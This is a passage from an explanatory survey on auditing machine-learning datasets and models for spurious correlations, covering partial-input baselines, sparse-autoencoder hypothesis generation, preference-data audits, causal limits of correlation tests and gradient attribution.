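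Drenkow and colleagues also compared detectability with how well a probe could read each attribute from a trained task model. On records of 34,386 intensive-care patients, with death as the label, the rank correlation between the two (Spearman's, for which 1 means identical order) ranged from 0.75 to 0.92 across six types of helper. Agreement was easier to reach here because many of the attributes were explicit in the input. A missing temperature, for instance, appeared as a negative number. On the skin images, the published figures for the seven attributes give a correlation of only about 0.46, although the probe's scores there also depend on how many values an attribute has. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the task model retains the attribute, and a model can retain information that it does not use for its predictions.

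These audits train neural networks, but they are called model-agnostic because they do not involve the task model. The helpers predict the attribute and never the label, so the results are relevant to any model later trained on the data. Each dataset and task needs only one audit. But detectability depends on the helper. A high value shows that the input contains a trace of the attribute or of something correlated with it, while a low value may only mean that the helper was too weak or had too few examples. Because the six types of helper gave somewhat different results on the intensive-care data, Drenkow and colleagues suggest using several of varying complexity.

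### Withholding part of the input

If nobody recorded which films have a tag, an auditor cannot use utility or detectability to find the tag. A *partial-input test* works without a list of features. The auditor first removes the part of the input essential to the task. For X-rays, this could mean covering the lungs. The auditor then trains a classifier on what remains and compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label.

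The best-known example is the hypothesis-only classifier for language inference. The word-based one that Gururangan and colleagues trained got 67% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MNLI test sets, where guessing would get about 35%. *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023) reports that a pretrained neural network got 69.4% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone. The same kind of network got 88.3% with both sentences. Most of the giveaways are probably in the choice of words, since a classifier that counts words and word pairs did nearly as well as the network when both saw only the hypothesis.

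The problem remains when language models replace the crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers given only the hypothesis had high accuracy on datasets from three language models. A classifier trained on one model's sentences also did much better on the other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' sentences contain similar cues to the label. Comparing two such datasets would therefore be a poor test of whether an association is spurious.

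A successful partial-input test shows that the remaining input contains a clue but does not identify it. Gururangan and colleagues had to look for the clues separately, and found that both individual words and length were informative. Half of SNLI's hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with five words or fewer are entailments. Some clues are legitimate. Poliak and colleagues accept that a model may sometimes be justified in using knowledge about the world. For example, a hypothesis that a dog is reading a newspaper probably contradicts any photo caption, and someone who knows that dogs can't read could guess this without seeing the caption.

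If a classifier given only one part of the input fails to predict the label, the dataset may still contain spurious features, because some exist only in the combination of the two parts. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. A classifier that never receives the premise cannot detect this pattern. It would also miss the word overlap that Ravuru and Srivastava validated on MNLI.

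Gururangan and colleagues used the test to divide examples by difficulty, labelling an example "easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" otherwise. The best of three full inference models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They interpret the gap as heavy reliance on artifacts, but some of the hard examples may be unusual or ambiguous sentences that would be difficult for any model. Training only on hard examples does not solve the problem, because filtering can create new artifacts. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in entailments and neutral sentences. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

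Speech datasets can be audited by testing whether the silence in the recordings predicts the label. Medical datasets often contain recordings of patients made in one room and of healthy volunteers made in another. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, recommend training a classifier on only the silent parts. If it can tell patients from volunteers, the microphone or the background noise must be associated with the diagnosis. Some researchers then filter out the noise. Ferrer and colleagues warn that the filter may work only on the silence, so the association may persist in the speech even if the silence no longer predicts the diagnosis.

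They also recommend a baseline that predicts the diagnosis from the speakers' age, sex and accent alone. These may be real risk factors, so an association is not necessarily spurious. But a model that receives audio could be estimating only the speaker's age, so its accuracy means little without this baseline for comparison. The baseline resembles a utility calculation for several attributes at once, so it can reveal attributes that predict the label only in combination.

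### Having a program propose the features

Neither method helps much in finding a property of the text that nobody recorded or thought to isolate, such as a sarcastic tone. A language model can read examples with different labels and suggest how they differ. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022) gives samples from two groups of texts to GPT-3, a language model, which completes a sentence about the difference with a phrase such as "is more positive". A second model, the verifier, then checks whether the description fits individual texts. The paper uses many sets of examples to generate 60 candidate descriptions for each pair of groups, so the results don't depend on a single sample. The same approach can work for images if a program first writes captions for them.

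Most differences between two large collections are uninteresting, so *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) also gives the model the purpose of the comparison, such as finding a drug's side effects. On artificial problems with known answers, stating the purpose made the system correct 12% more often. An auditor could state the purpose as finding differences unrelated to the task.

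A language model can read only a limited number of examples at once, and reading a whole dataset takes a lot of compute. Newer methods therefore use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that makes the internal representations of other networks easier to interpret. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text, and the individual numbers usually have no clear meaning. The autoencoder converts this list into a set of features, only a few of which can be active for any one text, and learns to reconstruct the original list from them. Because so few features are used to describe each text, each one tends to correspond to a recognisable concept.

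Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use this in a method called HypotheSAEs:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of all the texts.
2. Select the features that best predict the label, using a regression that sets most coefficients to zero.
3. Show a language model texts in which a selected feature is strongly or weakly active, and ask what distinguishes them.
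4. Have a language model mark which held-out texts fit each description, and test whether the marks predict the label.

The held-out test guards against chance findings, as in Ravuru and Srivastava's search, and also checks the language model's description of each feature. If the model has described a predictive feature wrongly, the marks on new texts will not predict the label well. Only 20 candidates reach this test, so the Bonferroni correction is far less severe than in a word-by-word search.

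On pairs of headlines for the same news story, 15 of the 20 descriptions were significant predictors of which headline got more clicks. Headlines that mentioned something surprising got more clicks, and those that included a question for the reader got fewer. Across three datasets, which also included restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, 45 of 60 descriptions were significant, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. HypotheSAEs cost about $1 for 200,000 reviews, while methods that have a language model read every review would have cost over $500.

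A feature can predict the label without being worth an auditor's attention. One rival method predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs, partly with descriptions that only restate the rating, such as disappointment with the overall experience.

The search can also return associations that exist only because of how groups are mixed in the data. In speeches to Congress, references to national parks predict the speaker's party because public land is unevenly distributed across the states. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) adapts HypotheSAEs to look for differences within groups that the researcher names, such as states or time periods. One version subtracts each group's average from the features and the label, then gives small groups extra weight. In a test with planted differences in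 uncommon topics, its descriptions matched those differences with an F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary selection. The other version lets a feature's effect vary between groups. It was the only method that worked when an association reversed from one period to another, but it was no better than the ordinary selection when the topics were uncommon.

An auditor could find the associations that Xu and colleagues want to discard, like the one with national parks, by running the ordinary and the adjusted selection on the same data and comparing the results. If a style of metal token predicted pneumonia only because it was more common at one hospital, the association would disappear once the hospital averages were subtracted.

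Some spurious associations do not involve a label. Language models learn from pairs of prompts and responses, and any property of the prompt can become associated with any property of the response. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, look for pairs of features that occur together unusually often although their descriptions have little in common. Without the second condition, the list would be full of pairs such as "dog" and "pet". They tested the method by planting ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. It recovered the combinations, while a language model that read the same texts found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

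In a sample of 10,000 training examples for Tulu 3, a chatbot, the method found that mathematical notation and lists in the prompt were correlated with the word "hope" in the response. The responses to many maths problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction to the language model that had generated the data. Jiang and colleagues then tested Tulu 3 with new prompts and found that it had learned to use the sentence too. It did so even in answers to some programming questions, if they had several parts and involved a named character, as the maths problems did. The correlation in the data suggested that the model might behave this way, but the new prompts were needed to show what triggered the behaviour.

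An autoencoder can only identify features it has learned. Jiang and colleagues used one with 65,536 features, of which about 61,500 had descriptions. They suggest that the rest may be missing because the company that released the autoencoder had removed many features related to harmful content. An auditor might therefore miss a spurious association with such content. If the auditor already suspects a particular feature, simpler methods can test it. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering unknown concepts, but that many other methods suit known ones.

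### Auditing human preferences

Chatbot developers collect *preference data* by showing people two responses to a prompt and asking which is better. They use these choices to train a *reward model*, which predicts the choice and guides the chatbot's training. The features are the differences between the two responses, and the label is the person's choice. If people tend to choose longer answers, for example, the chatbot may learn to be long-winded.

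Auditors can test a dataset for a list of suspected traits, as *Feedback Forensics* (2025) does for three datasets. It gives each trait a strength, which is positive if people favour the trait. Verbosity scored 0.34, 0.16 and 0.26. Politeness scored 0.14 and 0.15 in two of the datasets but only 0.01 in the third, which came from a public website for comparing chatbots.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) find the traits automatically. They subtract the embedding of one response in each pair from that of the other and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It learns 32 features for each dataset, and about four are active for a typical pair. A language model describes each feature from five pairs of responses. A second language model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results don't match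 its activity. Finally, they estimate how much each remaining feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length fixed.

The features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672 over seven datasets, while a reward model, which can use anything in the text, reached 0.766. The features therefore miss about a third of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and that third could include the effect of a spurious feature. The researchers also compared the features with the reasons that some annotators had written for their choices. At least one active feature matched the reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for inactive features picked at random.

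Some of the results from the separate datasets contradict each other:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (the public website) | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF (an early dataset from Anthropic) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
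| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

Users of LMArena voted against refusals even when the other response was unsafe, while the annotators of HH-RLHF preferred that the chatbot refuse. Flippant jokes helped a response in LMArena and hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine such datasets, which could give the chatbot contradictory signals. The conversations also differ, so the conflict may not come entirely from people's tastes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that HH-RLHF consists mainly of factual exchanges and that the LMArena data contain more invalid claims.

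The sustainability result is the clearest example of a spurious feature. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. The dataset's makers had prompted a language model for responses with diverse values, and some of those responses brought up the environment where it was not relevant. The annotators probably did not dislike environmentalism, since 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic, even in answers to questions about the environment.

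The analysis controls for length but not for every other difference between two responses. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the features may not cause people's choices, but add that a model can learn a feature even if it doesn't.

To test how much the refusals mattered, they took up to 1,000 of the LMArena examples where the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the labels so that the refusal won, and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% with the original model to 46.2% with the new one, and other scores did not change significantly. Guessing would score 25%, so far above 8.9% that the original model must have learned to prefer unsafe answers. The swap shows that the audit had found examples that affect this behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the feature was described correctly, since a model trained on the swapped labels could be responding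 to anything the refusals have in common.

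## What can correlation not tell us about a feature?

A data audit can flag a feature that belongs to the task, or miss one that a model could use as a shortcut. Larger samples reduce errors due to chance, but these two errors can remain even when every count is exact.

### Is every association with a single word spurious?

The test that Gardner and colleagues devised for words treats any association with the label as an artifact. They justify this with an argument about what it takes to understand language, and their main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews:

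1. A sentence gets its meaning from the way its parts combine, and each part alone is largely uninformative about the whole.
2. "Amazing" can therefore occur in a negative review, for example after "not" or in a sarcastic remark. Competent readers know this and don't judge a review by that word alone.
3. If "amazing" predicts the label in a dataset, a model can get many answers right without working out how the words combine.
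4. In a dataset for testing whether machines understand language, each label should therefore be equally likely given any single word, and any departure from this is spurious.

The same correlation in the same data can be useful in one project and spurious in another, depending on the purpose of the dataset. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is more common in positive reviews, and that a developer who only wants to classify reviews accurately would gain from using that correlation. This fits Bell and Wang's finding that researchers judge a correlation more by how it serves their goals than by any fixed statistical criterion.

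The argument is most convincing for language inference, where the label describes a relation between two sentences and a word such as "cat" has no obvious bearing on it. Gardner and colleagues allow an exception in their own data, a correlation that they don't count as an artifact. A phrase that begins with "of" can attach to the verb "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic constructions, so those two words almost determine whether the phrase attaches to the verb.

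Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies with a toy grammar for restaurant reviews. Each sentence names a dish, then has a verb that may be negated, then an adjective, as in "the pizza was not too greasy". The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective. Reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, and a number α between −1 and 1 sets how strong this tendency is:

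| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

If α is 0.5, positive reviews of pizza make up 37.5% of all reviews and negative ones 12.5%, so a review containing "pizza" is positive 75% of the time. Yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a sentence never changes its sentiment. An auditor would want to find this association, because α could easily be negative in a city that prefers sushi.

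"Delicious" is a different case from "pizza". Suppose reviewers negate the verb in a tenth of all sentences, whatever the sentiment. Then 90% of the sentences with a favourable adjective are positive, and replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" always reverses the sentiment. Gardner and colleagues' rule classes both "pizza" and "delicious" as spurious. Eisenstein objects that it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but much harder to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. A word's frequency tends to vary more between sources than its meaning does.

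Still, a model that used only the adjective would be fragile. If reviewers elsewhere negated 40% of their sentences, its accuracy would fall from 90% to 60%. "Delicious" is relevant to the task, but it reliably predicts the label only in combination with the verb.

The same grammar can also produce the opposite result, in which words that determine the label appear to have nothing to do with it. This happens when reviewers negate exactly half of their sentences:

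| Sentence ending | Sentiment | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| was delicious | Positive | 25% |
| was not disappointing | Positive | 25% |
| was disappointing | Negative | 25% |
| was not delicious | Negative | 25% |

"Delicious" and "not" are now each as common in negative sentences as in positive ones. Each word therefore has zero mutual information with the sentiment, but changing either one reverses the sentiment.

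Such a balance would be very unlikely, because at any other rate of negation the verb or the adjective predicts the label, and each rule added to the grammar adds another condition for balance. Eisenstein concludes that datasets in which no single word predicts the label must be extremely rare. Given enough data, an auditor who follows Gardner and colleagues will flag nearly every word, so a flag is weak evidence that a word is spurious.

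Ranking features by strength does not separate spurious features from relevant ones either. When *FiLoRA* (2026) ranked groups of features by mutual information with the label, spurious uses outnumbered relevant ones in several of the top 20 groups. Ravuru and Srivastava worry about candidates that are coincidental, or that are definitional because the pattern is part of what the label means. A second test on new data can remove the coincidental candidates, but the definitional ones will still pass.

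### Words that matter only in context

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to describe the difference between "pizza" and "not". For examples that have both the feature and the label, the *probability of necessity* is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label. For examples that have neither, the *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

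The name "Spielberg" in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency for the label. Negation in language inference is often necessary but not sufficient. For example, "the differential will not grow" contradicts the premise that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. But adding "not" to an arbitrary hypothesis often doesn't produce a contradiction. Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious to the extent that it is insufficient, and they admit that this could make every feature in language spurious. Their distinction between irrelevant and necessary features is more useful than that definition because it separates features a model should ignore from those it must use.

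They showed the practical difference with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and the MNLI inference data. The irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to some hypotheses. The necessary feature was word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. They balanced the labels within each group of examples, trained on one group and tested on the other. Performance was similar with and without "!!". But models trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training. The two groups probably require different knowledge. An entailment with high overlap may depend on one pair of synonyms, while one with low overlap may depend on a fact about the world, such as that northern Canada is cold.

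Joshi and colleagues also erased each feature from the model's internal activations. Erasing "!!" had little effect on accuracy at the task. Erasing overlap caused a large drop in accuracy on the examples they measured, which were high-overlap pairs without entailment. An auditor who flagged both features for removal would have given good advice about "!!" but bad advice about overlap.

Necessary features also complicate the usual test of reliance, which is to change the feature and see whether the model's answer changes. Changing a necessary feature such as "not" should change the answer. The alternative is to keep the feature and vary the rest of the sentence, but this introduces other differences. For example, RoBERTa correctly classified 93.6% of high-overlap pairs without entailment from MNLI, but only 56.2% of those from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. HANS also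 contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives, so overlap may not explain the whole gap.

### How far can balancing go?

If every association with a single word is suspect, one remedy is to add or remove examples until no word predicts a label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this leaves too much in the data or takes too much out. Their smallest example is a training set of four reviews:

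| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' standard. But a model can still memorise the four phrases. It would then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and would have no basis for labelling "good" alone. Context can reverse the meaning of a phrase as well as a word, so the reason for suspecting single words applies equally to pairs.

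Balancing the word pairs as well would mean adding a negative "very good", a positive "very bad" and so on, which would leave a model nothing to learn. The same happens in any dataset where every combination of words, up to the length of the longest text, is equally common under each label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate amount of balancing could remove all the spurious associations and keep the useful ones.

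Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else about a situation should assume so. Such defaults can mislead. When Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant, it called the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence. They would rather have a model abstain or ask for more context than lose its defaults altogether. But they think a model should not fall back on social stereotypes.

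For an audit, Eisenstein's approach seems better than Gardner and colleagues' stricter rule. He recommends focusing on features that predict the label even though changing them would not change the label. The stricter rule suits people building a test of language understanding who can control its contents.

### The same table from different causes

Eisenstein's criterion needs information that the counts do not contain. Suppose an audit of 1,000 reviews produces this table for an unnamed word:

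| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| With the word | 375 | 125 |
| Without the word | 125 | 375 |

The odds ratio is 9 and the mutual information is 0.19 bits. The word could be "pizza", with α at 0.5 and "sushi" in all the other reviews. It could also be "delicious", if reviewers negate a quarter of their sentences and the other reviews say "disappointing". Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" would never change a review's sentiment, but replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" always would. A million more reviews would give the same percentages, and no formula applied to those percentages would distinguish the two cases.

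Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, makes this a general principle. He calls a concept associational if one can define it from the joint distribution of the observed variables, meaning how often each combination of values occurs. Odds ratios are associational, but spurious correlation is a causal concept. A causal conclusion therefore always rests on a causal assumption that observational data cannot test. Statistical assumptions tend to matter less as data accumulate, but a mistaken causal assumption can distort the conclusion as much in a large sample as in a small one.

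Measuring more features does not remove the ambiguity. Imagine two binary features recorded at two hospitals of equal size, with independent errors:

| | Feature 1 matches the diagnosis | Feature 2 matches the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 80% at both hospitals | 90% at one, 70% at the other |
| Explanation B | 90% at one, 70% at the other | 80% at both hospitals |

In the pooled data, both features match the diagnosis for 64% of patients, only feature 1 for 16%, only feature 2 for 16%, and neither for 4%. Both explanations produce these figures, although feature 1 is the stable feature in one and feature 2 in the other. *ZIN* (2022) proves that such a rival explanation always exists when the spurious features are associated with the label and the only evidence is the pooled distribution of features and labels. In this example, a record of each patient's hospital would show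 which explanation is correct, provided the hospitals do not share the same bias.

Correlations alone also don't determine which variables to hold fixed. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, considers data in which a treatment looks helpful overall but harmful within each subgroup, or the reverse. Identical numbers can require different analyses, depending on what the subgroups are. If they are men and women, and sex influences who gets the treatment, the analyst should trust the separate tables. If they are patients with high and low blood pressure after treatment, the analyst should trust the combined table, because changing blood pressure may be how the treatment works.

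An association can reverse repeatedly as an analyst controls for more attributes. Students who smoke might get higher grades than non-smokers overall, lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again once the analyst also accounts for parents' income. An auditor needs a reason to control for each recorded attribute, and that reason has to come from knowledge of how the data arose.

An intervention can provide some of the missing information. In the review example, someone could replace the unnamed word in a few dozen sentences and ask people to label the results. All the labels would change if the word was "delicious", but none would if it was "pizza". Joshi and colleagues suggest using a language model to propose replacements, but a person still has to check the edited sentences, which is too much work to do for every word in a dataset. The test is unnecessary for a name like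 "Titanic", where ordinary knowledge of film reviews is enough.

Editing is less helpful when the label causes the feature. Erasing either the shadow or the tag from a pneumonia patient's X-ray doesn't cure the patient, so the edits don't distinguish the two. Checking whether the illness produces the feature isn't enough either, because a collapsed lung leads to a chest tube, which is a treatment. Even someone who knew all the causes would therefore still have to judge which features a model should use for the task.

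Even a clearly spurious association may not harm a particular model. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports that models given both the premise and the hypothesis largely succeeded on edited examples that hypothesis-only models were bound to fail.

### Shortcuts that no single feature reveals

Correlation can also miss shortcuts. BiasSeeker ranks fields one at a time, on Wang and colleagues' assumption that every shortcut shares information with the label. That assumption is not true in general.

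Suppose a hospital has an old scanner and a new one, and technicians tag every film. At the old scanner, they put the tag in the left corner for ward patients and in the right corner for outpatients. At the new scanner, they do the opposite. Nine in ten ward patients are ill, compared with one in ten outpatients.

| Scanner | Corner with the tag | Films | Ill patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Left | 250 | 225 |
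| Old | Right | 250 | 25 |
| New | Left | 250 | 25 |
| New | Right | 250 | 225 |

Half the patients with a tag in the left corner are ill, and so are half of those with a tag in the right corner. The same is true of the two scanners. Each feature therefore has an odds ratio of 1 and mutual information of 0 bits. Together they predict the diagnosis correctly for 90% of patients, and their joint mutual information is

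$$1-H(0.9)=1-0.469=0.531\ \text{bits}$$

That is nearly twice the 0.278 bits for the tag in hospital A. A model that learned this rule would change its answer whenever the tag moved to the other corner, so it would rely on a feature that is not associated with the label. The rule would fail at any hospital with a different tagging practice.

A weaker version of the assumption is correct. If a group of features helps a model predict the label, the group as a whole must share information with the label. Wang and colleagues describe AMI as capturing "first-order correlations", which are all that a test of single features can show.

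Exact cancellation is as unlikely here as in Eisenstein's grammar, but near-cancellation causes much the same problem. If the old scanner takes 60% of the films and everything else stays the same, 58% of the patients with a tag on the left are ill. The corner now has about 0.02 bits of mutual information. That is statistically significant in 1,000 films, but it would put the corner far down a ranking. The pair still has 0.53 bits.

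Neural networks can learn such combinations. Joshi and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of ten symbols. In one task, the label was 1 if either the first two symbols matched or the symbol "2" was present, but not both. A probe could easily detect "2" from the network's activations even when "2" had no association with the label. In a second task, the label depended only on the first two symbols, and "2" became harder to detect as its association with the label weakened. "2" was a legitimate feature in the first task, but the mathematics would be the same for a spurious one.

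Two features can jointly reveal information that neither reveals alone, which information theorists call *synergistic* information. In *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024) split the information that two sets of features have about a label into four parts: information unique to the first set, information unique to the second, redundant information that both sets contain, and synergistic information. They measure a dataset's spuriousness by the unique information in the features that someone has already classed as spurious.

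This measure is zero when a spurious feature only repeats information that the relevant features already contain about the label, which is an improvement on plain mutual information. But it is also zero whenever the spurious set has no mutual information with the label. In the scanner example, it would be zero for the corner alone and could be positive only if the auditor put the corner and the scanner in the same set.

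Withholding part of the input does not solve the problem either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, added one code word to each premise in SNLI and another to each hypothesis:

| Label | Code words in premise and hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | A and B, C and D, or E and F |
| Contradiction | A and F, C and B, or E and D |
| Neutral | A and D, C and F, or E and B |

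Every code word occurs with all three labels, so neither sentence's code word reveals the answer on its own. A model that receives both sentences can get every label right by looking up the pair of code words.

Feng and colleagues found a milder form of this in the unaltered dataset. A classifier that received only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples the first classifier got wrong. Each SNLI premise is a caption paired with one hypothesis for each label, so a word from the caption alone should have almost no association with the label. Most of the gain must come from combinations of premise and hypothesis words, such as "camera" in the premise with "crying" in the hypothesis. People usually smile at cameras, and the correct label for that example was contradiction. Feng and colleagues regard these combinations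 as artifacts because the noun looks useless to a person, but some may reflect reasonable guesses about the world.

### The cost of testing pairs

One suspected pair is easy to test with Woolf's test, which compares odds ratios between scanners just as well as between hospitals. The odds ratio between a tag on the left and illness is 81 at the old scanner and 1/81 at the new one, and the difference between their logarithms is about 21 times its standard error.

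The number of pairs is a bigger obstacle. A list of 300 packet fields has about 45,000 pairs, which a computer can test quickly. SNLI's 28,000 words form about 392 million pairs and 3.7 trillion triples. The Bonferroni correction for all the pairs would by itself raise the threshold only modestly, from a *z* of 4.96 to about 6.6.

Rarity is a bigger obstacle to detecting combinations of features. In a dataset of 500,000 examples with two equally common labels, a word that appears in 1% of examples occurs 5,000 times, and it passes the corrected test if at least 53.5% of those examples have the same label. Two such words, if unrelated, appear together in only 50 examples, and at least 47 of those must have the same label for the pair to pass. Features with many values reach this limit sooner. Two features with 50 values each have 2,500 possible combinations, most of which would occur once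 or never in a sample of 2,000 films.

An auditor could save effort by testing only pairs in which each feature is associated with the label on its own, but this would exclude the scanner and the corner. The auditor could also train a helper model on all the recorded features. A good score would show that some combination of features predicts the label, but not which one, and a poor score wouldn't rule one out, because the helper could have missed it. An ordinary decision tree, for example, could miss the combination of scanner and corner because it splits on one feature at a time, and neither feature improves its predictions at the first split.

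Shortcuts can also involve more than two features. *Complexity Matters* (2024) builds artificial datasets in which the spurious feature is a function of several inputs. If that function returns whether an odd number of random inputs equal 1, no smaller combination of those inputs will correlate with the label.

### Features missing from the list

Every test so far requires someone or something to supply the features. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) points out that human annotators may overlook low-level patterns they cannot perceive, such as faint regularities in pixels. Inspecting the examples one by one cannot replace a test. Feng and colleagues note that an artifact is visible only in aggregate, and that a single contradiction containing the word "sleeping" looks normal.

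They also doubt that a longer list can ever be complete. Anyone who could write down every test a language model should pass would already have a set of rules that solved the task. The same applies to concepts that a language model proposes, because the model can propose only what it can put into words.

Some shortcuts do not exist in the dataset. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) studies systems in which one network, the generator, selects a piece of each text and a second network, the predictor, classifies the text from that piece. Suppose positive and negative reviews contain commas and full stops equally often. If the generator happens to select commas from positive reviews and full stops from negative ones, the predictor can learn that a comma means "positive". Training then reinforces the generator's selections because they lead to correct predictions. The generator created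 this association between punctuation and sentiment, so an audit of the original reviews would correctly find none. The padding on the aeroplane photographs was also absent from the original data.

### When an audit finds nothing

An audit that flags no features rules out only the associations it could have detected. That can still be quite informative about a single named feature. With 1,000 films from hospital B, the odds ratio between tag and illness is 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.78 to 1.28. Even at the upper end, a model using only the tag would be right about 53% of the time. With 20 films in the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.17 to 5.8, so the audit would rule out very little. Neither interval rules out that the tag might help predict illness when combined with the scanner.

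Finding no spurious features is even weaker evidence that there are none if a similar test was used to decide what to include in the dataset. SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset, uses wrong answers selected because they fooled a group of classifiers, some of which received only part of the input. The first models scored 59%, but BERT, a pretrained language model that received the full input, soon reached 86%. Feng and colleagues warn that a dataset built this way may be just difficult enough to fool the classifiers used as filters. We cannot tell from BERT's score alone whether BERT understood the questions better or found patterns that the filters missed.

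An auditor who has good reason to suspect a bias may not be justified in ignoring it just because a test finds nothing. For speech datasets that may be biased, Ferrer and colleagues recommend using features that experts have designed to withstand changes in recording conditions, even if the silent parts of the recordings no longer predict the diagnosis.

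## How do attribution, concept tests and probes diagnose a trained model?

The common methods for finding out which features a trained model uses have different requirements and answer different questions:

| Method | What it needs besides the model | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | An input, a class and usually a baseline | How much did each part of this input contribute to the score for this class? |
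| SpRAy | Heatmaps for many inputs | Which patterns recur among the heatmaps? |
| TCAV, a concept test | Examples with and without a named concept | In what share of a class would slightly more of the concept raise the class's score? |
| Probe | Inputs labelled with a property | Can a small classifier recover the property from the model's activations? |
| Influence ranking | The training data | Which training examples did most to help or harm this prediction? |
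| Counterfactual edit | A way to change the feature alone | How much does the prediction change? |

Most of these methods are for neural networks, which process an input in layers. Each layer passes a list of numbers, its *activations*, to the next layer, and the last layer produces a score for each class.

### Attribution

Attribution is easiest to understand in a linear model. Suppose a model calculates its score for pneumonia as

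$$\text{score}=3\times\text{tag}+2\times\text{shadow}$$

where the tag is 1 or 0 and the shadow runs from 0 for clear lungs to 1. A tagged film with a shadow of 0.5 scores 4, of which the tag contributes 3 and the shadow 1. As Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note, people who work with linear models routinely multiply coefficients by feature values in this way to debug predictions.

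A neural network has no fixed coefficients, but it has a *gradient*, the rate at which the score changes as each input changes and the others stay fixed. In the linear model, the gradient is 3 for the tag and 2 for the shadow on every film, tagged or not. The gradient therefore measures the effect of a small change, and multiplying it by the feature's value gives an estimate of the feature's contribution.

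Even then, gradients can miss an important feature. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input is given no importance even though the output depends entirely on it. Gradients could miss a tag in the same way if it had already pushed a network's confidence to its maximum.

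*Integrated gradients*, their solution, starts from a baseline input *x′*, such as a black image, and changes it gradually into the real input *x*. The attribution for feature *i* is its total change multiplied by its average gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the function that levels off, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the input changes by 2, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the whole score. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's scores for the input and the baseline. Approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 evaluations of the network.

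The choice of baseline can change the result. Here are the attributions for the linear model with two baselines, a blank film and an average film (tag 0.5, shadow 0.4):

| Film | Score | Compared with a blank film | Compared with an average film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged, shadow 0.5 | 4 | Tag 3, shadow 1 | Tag 1.5, shadow 0.2 |
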